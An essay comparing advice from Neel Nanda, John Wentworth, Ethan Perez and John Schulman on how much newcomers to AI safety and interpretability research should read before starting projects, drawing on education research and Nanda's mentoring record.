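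Rules on using language models in applications differ. For his autumn 2025 cohort, Nanda let applicants use models for anything, including the write-up, because he wanted to see how well they did research with the tools they would use in practice. He warned that he would reject anything that read like "LLM slop". MATS has stricter rules for the programme starting in January 2027. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, applicants may not use language models to write any part of their application unless a form or work test explicitly permits it, and MATS may disqualify those who do.

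A public project can still help a newcomer get an interview, but they should expect questions about it. To prepare, they can have a model write questions about their own code, a method Balepur and colleagues used in their trial. The questions might cover which of two equivalent snippets the code contains, or what would happen if a particular line changed. The newcomer should answer without looking at the code.

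## When is it better to study first?

Other researchers have written guides for newcomers, and they disagree about how much to study before starting. In *Study Guide* (2021), John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), observes that researchers' recommendations usually match their own path and the kind of work they do. Nanda fits this pattern. He told 80,000 Hours that he tried out AI safety by doing three internships in a gap year, and he now works in a field of quick experiments. Wentworth also fits it, as a theorist who recommends studying a lot.

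### What other guides recommend

Two more guides are useful for comparison. Ethan Perez wrote *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) mainly for people he supervises, who run experiments on language models outside interpretability. John Schulman, who developed several well-known algorithms for training AI systems by trial and error, wrote *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020) for new researchers in machine learning generally.

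| Guide | Kind of research | What comes first | Who chooses the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Experiments on the internals of models | At most a month of basics, mixed with coding | A mentor, or the newcomer by extending a paper |
| Perez | Other experiments on language models | A quick look at earlier work, alongside small experiments | Often the supervisor, for a first project |
| Schulman | New machine learning methods | Textbooks, papers and reimplementing published algorithms | The researcher, with advice from experienced colleagues |
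| Wentworth | Mathematical theory of agents | Broad technical study, from economics to biology | The researcher |

Wentworth's advice differs most from Nanda's. Both consider linear algebra essential, but Nanda suggests a video series and some exercises written by a language model, whereas Wentworth needed three textbooks and four courses to learn it well. Wentworth's study list also includes game theory, control theory and synthetic biology, and typing it out took him about eight hours.

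He works on problems that nobody knows how to approach, and he assumes that the obvious tools have already failed. A useful idea might come from almost any field, so he wants people to know a little about many of them. They can look up the details of a technique later, but only if they know it exists. Experiments don't help much with this, because a theorist who has never come across a relevant idea from economics may not notice that anything is missing.

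Even so, Wentworth doesn't want people to finish the list before they begin. He says they don't need all of it and can often skip prerequisites. He also suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them. He studied most of these topics himself because they were relevant to a problem that interested him, which is close to Nanda's view that people find out what to learn by doing projects. One reader came back to the guide after four years, having studied roughly what it recommends, and said it remained to be seen whether this would help improve the world.

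Perez is much closer to Nanda. He considers reading papers "generally not very important" compared with running experiments. When he describes a strong collaborator, he gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly and 20% to driving the direction of the project. He makes exceptions when people start a new project, when a very relevant paper comes out during one, and when they work in an area with a lot of relevant prior research, such as defending models against inputs designed to fool them. The last exception suggests that the case for reading first gets stronger as a field matures. Interpretability has many more papers now than when Nanda entered it, though people also have better tools for searching them.

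*ML Safety Research Advice* (gabem, 2024) outlines an even shorter preparation than Nanda's month, a 12-hour course in the technical basics for people who already know some coding, calculus and linear algebra. Four of those hours cover transformers and language models.

Schulman recommends more study, and suggests that people early in their careers divide their reading about evenly between textbooks and papers. A conference paper usually has one main new idea and a background section too short to learn from, while a good textbook presents decades of ideas in a sensible order. He also advises spending a lot of time reimplementing published algorithms, and trying to improve on the best results once they are easy to reproduce. Nanda also suggests replicating papers, but he would let people move on to their own questions much sooner.

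Schulman warns that people who learn only what their current project requires tend to stop improving once they know the basics. This is a serious objection to letting projects determine what to study, because a researcher can't learn from a project that a method they never considered would have been useful. He recommends setting aside time for general study throughout a career, which doesn't require a long delay at the start. Someone following Nanda's advice could spend one afternoon a week on a textbook without slowing their projects much.

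The two also disagree about when to give up. Nanda's default after a sprint is to switch projects, while Schulman thinks switching too often is the more common mistake. They probably disagree because they have different kinds of research in mind. A new algorithm can show no sign of working until the researcher gets every detail right, so a week without progress on one is a much weaker reason to stop than a week of studying a small language model without learning anything.

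The kind of research doesn't fully explain when people recommend studying first. *Advice for machine learning PhD students*, on the website of Aalto University in Finland, covers a field where experiments matter a lot, yet it ranks reading first among a researcher's activities and coding last, because "your equations will live, your code will be forgotten". PhD students have years to become experts, so a few months of reading takes up a smaller share of their time. They may also care more about contributing theory.

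How much to read first also depends on who chooses the problem. According to *How to get into Independent Research on Alignment Agency*, Wentworth sets his own research agenda, so he has to judge for himself which questions are worth years of work. Perez often sets the direction for people on their first project, and they can rely on his knowledge of earlier work. A newcomer with neither a supervisor nor much knowledge of the field has more reason to read before committing to a long project.

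### Repeating known work

People who read little may spend weeks discovering something that others already know. Stephen Casper made a similar criticism of the field in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), arguing that interpretability researchers in the AI safety community had cut themselves off from related work and sometimes reinvented or renamed it. For example, he thought their work on how models pack many concepts into the same activations overlapped with older research on getting networks to represent concepts separately. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe how mechanistic interpretability developed as a separate community alongside researchers already studying the internals of language models.

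If they are right, solving the problem would require newcomers to read beyond the papers that interpretability researchers recommend to each other. Linear probes show why this can be worthwhile. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that these simple classifiers are much older than mechanistic interpretability, and that he has become enthusiastic about them because they take little compute and work well. He finds it slightly embarrassing that such an old technique is among the most useful in the field.

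Nanda agrees that interpretability researchers often repeat earlier work by accident. He doesn't think this matters in mini-projects, because people do them to learn. A newcomer who unknowingly reproduces a published result in three days has still practised running experiments, and can compare their answer with the published one. Repetition matters more in sprints, which people may want to publish. He expects people at that stage to search for earlier work before they start, read the most relevant papers properly, and gradually get to know the literature.

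Nanda thinks newcomers have much less excuse for not checking for earlier work now that language models can search the web and summarise what they find. The models should also work better than a keyword search when two groups use different names for the same idea, since a newcomer could describe an experiment in plain language and ask what researchers in other fields would call it. It is harder to decide whether the search results leave anything worth doing. Nanda also warns that other researchers won't believe a result if its author doesn't know the standard methods and comparisons. To learn these, a newcomer would need to read some of the similar papers closely, not just list them, or ask somebody who has read them.

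Perez thinks newcomers worry about this too much. In his experience, junior researchers overestimate how similar other people's work is to their own, and almost never find that someone has already done their project. When they do, he considers it a gift, because they can compare results and move on to a newer question. But he is writing about areas of alignment where few people work on the same problem. An established researcher can also be more relaxed about losing a project than someone who needs a first publication.

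Reading can even lead researchers to duplicate each other's work. Schulman points out that researchers around the world read the same papers and so have similar ideas for improving on them. He recommends working towards a specific goal, because this leads people to ask questions that others aren't asking. During his PhD, he wanted a simulated robot to learn to run. When DeepMind published impressive results on Atari games, many researchers rushed to improve its method. Schulman had already explored that approach and decided it didn't suit his problem, so he carried on with a different one, which led to his best-known algorithms.

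Nanda suggests starting by extending a published paper. This is a clear example of what Schulman warns about, since many other people will think of the obvious extensions. That is fine for a project the newcomer will throw away, but riskier for one they hope to publish, especially if the original paper is popular.

### Exhausted topics

Reading older papers can also lead newcomers into the fads that Nanda warns about, several of which he contributed to himself.

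One is the study of small models trained on mathematical tasks. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he examined the weights of a model trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. He found that the model had learned an unexpected algorithm based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. The result was exciting because it showed that people could work out what a network had learned. Researchers now know that this is sometimes possible, and he doubts that they will learn much about real models from further details of such artificial ones.

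He is also less keen on projects that only identify which parts of a model produce a particular behaviour. Researchers have done this many times and often learned little, because the parts had no clear meaning. He still recommends learning the techniques, but a new project has to use them to find out something less obvious. He thinks small refinements of sparse autoencoders made sense while researchers hoped the tool would transform the field.

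Reading more doesn't reliably stop people from choosing such topics. Famous papers are often old, and researchers who lose interest in a subject usually just stop writing about it. Someone could read 20 good papers on sparse autoencoders without learning that many of their authors had moved on. Recent papers help, but it is probably quicker to ask someone in the field which topics they would no longer start on.

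Nanda's own list of promising topics has the same weakness, because he wrote it in September 2025. He presents his warnings as nudges and accepts that he may be wrong about a direction someone believes in. He puts the warnings after the advice on mini-projects because he doesn't want people to worry about fads while they are still learning to run experiments.

### What research on teaching suggests

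Education researchers have long argued about whether students should attempt problems before or after being taught the method. In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued that novices need explicit instruction. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once, so a novice struggling to find a solution has little capacity left for learning. Novices learn more by studying a fully worked solution, but this advantage shrinks as they learn more about the subject.

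*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur, gives more support to starting with problems. It combined 53 studies comparing students who attempted problems before instruction with students who had the instruction first. Those who began with problems did better by 0.36 standard deviations on average, which would put a typical student among them ahead of about 64% of the instruction-first group. The advantage was as high as 0.58 standard deviations when teachers closely followed a method called productive failure, in which students attempt a problem that can be approached in several ways and the teacher then uses their attempts to explain the standard solution. Among children in the second to fifth grades, the results favoured instruction first.

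These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kirschner and his colleagues were mainly criticising teaching that leaves novices to discover things for themselves, whereas the students in the studies Sinha and Kapur analysed all received instruction in the end. The meta-analysis therefore supports trying something before studying it, but not skipping the studying.

The results apply best to parts of Nanda's programme that have known answers. Before reading how Arditi and colleagues found the direction that controls refusal, a newcomer could spend an afternoon looking for it themselves. They would then read the paper with their own attempt in mind, much as students listen to a teacher after struggling with a problem. Tutorials work similarly if people try the exercises before looking at the solutions.

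In an original project, no teacher explains the right answer afterwards. A newcomer may fail without finding out why, or reach a wrong conclusion and keep believing it. Classroom studies also mostly test whether students have learned the material in a lesson, not whether they can choose a good question or notice a flaw in their own experiment, so they offer much weaker evidence about how to learn these research skills. For these skills, newcomers need to get some of the feedback a teacher would give from a mentor or from carefully comparing their work with published research.

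Someone who can't yet program should take a programming course first, because they would spend a mini-project struggling with Python and learn little about models.

### What Nanda's mentees show

By July 2025, Nanda had mentored about 50 people over four years. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, said about seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies and that several others had important government or regulatory roles.

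This doesn't show that they did better because they studied less. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he tries to select people who already work fairly well on their own and have decent judgement about what to do next. Such people might also have succeeded after three months of reading. Many of them publish quickly, but that is an imperfect measure of success. Nanda cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which suggested that an independent committee would have rejected half of the papers chosen as highlights.

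The mentoring probably matters too. Nanda puts his mentees in pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. He often doesn't read their code. He mainly helps them decide what to do, which takes him little time but would be hard for them to do alone. In his guide, he says that a good mentor also points people to relevant papers, tells them which comparisons other researchers will expect, and stops them from repeating earlier work. His mentees could therefore read little partly because they could draw on what he had read.

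Nanda could test whether more reading helps by asking a random half of the people in his online training phase to spend two extra weeks reading before their first project. Researchers who didn't know who was in which group could then judge the work each person had produced by the end. One cohort of about 32 participants would reveal only a very large difference, so he would have to repeat the experiment several times. Comparing the mentees with rejected applicants wouldn't show whether more reading helps, because the two groups differ in ability and only one had a mentor.

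### People who need the opposite advice

Wiblin told Nanda that he had become nervous about giving career advice on the show, because what helps one person can harm another. Nanda agreed that listeners should take what he said with "a mountain of salt". He was more confident in his advice about how to do research, because he had supervised many people. But he acknowledged that he selects a certain kind of person and that interpretability is a certain kind of field.

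He also warned that people tend to think they need more of what they already overdo. A newcomer who has read papers for six months may find Wentworth's guide convincing and spend another six months on textbooks. Someone who has abandoned five projects because they never understood the basics may prefer Nanda's guide and start another.

Nanda thinks people can sometimes tell whether they tend to study too much or too little. Looking at what they did over the past month probably helps more than asking which advice sounds right. Someone with pages of notes and no experiments should start a project, while someone who has several unfinished experiments and keeps getting stuck on the same concept should stop and study it.
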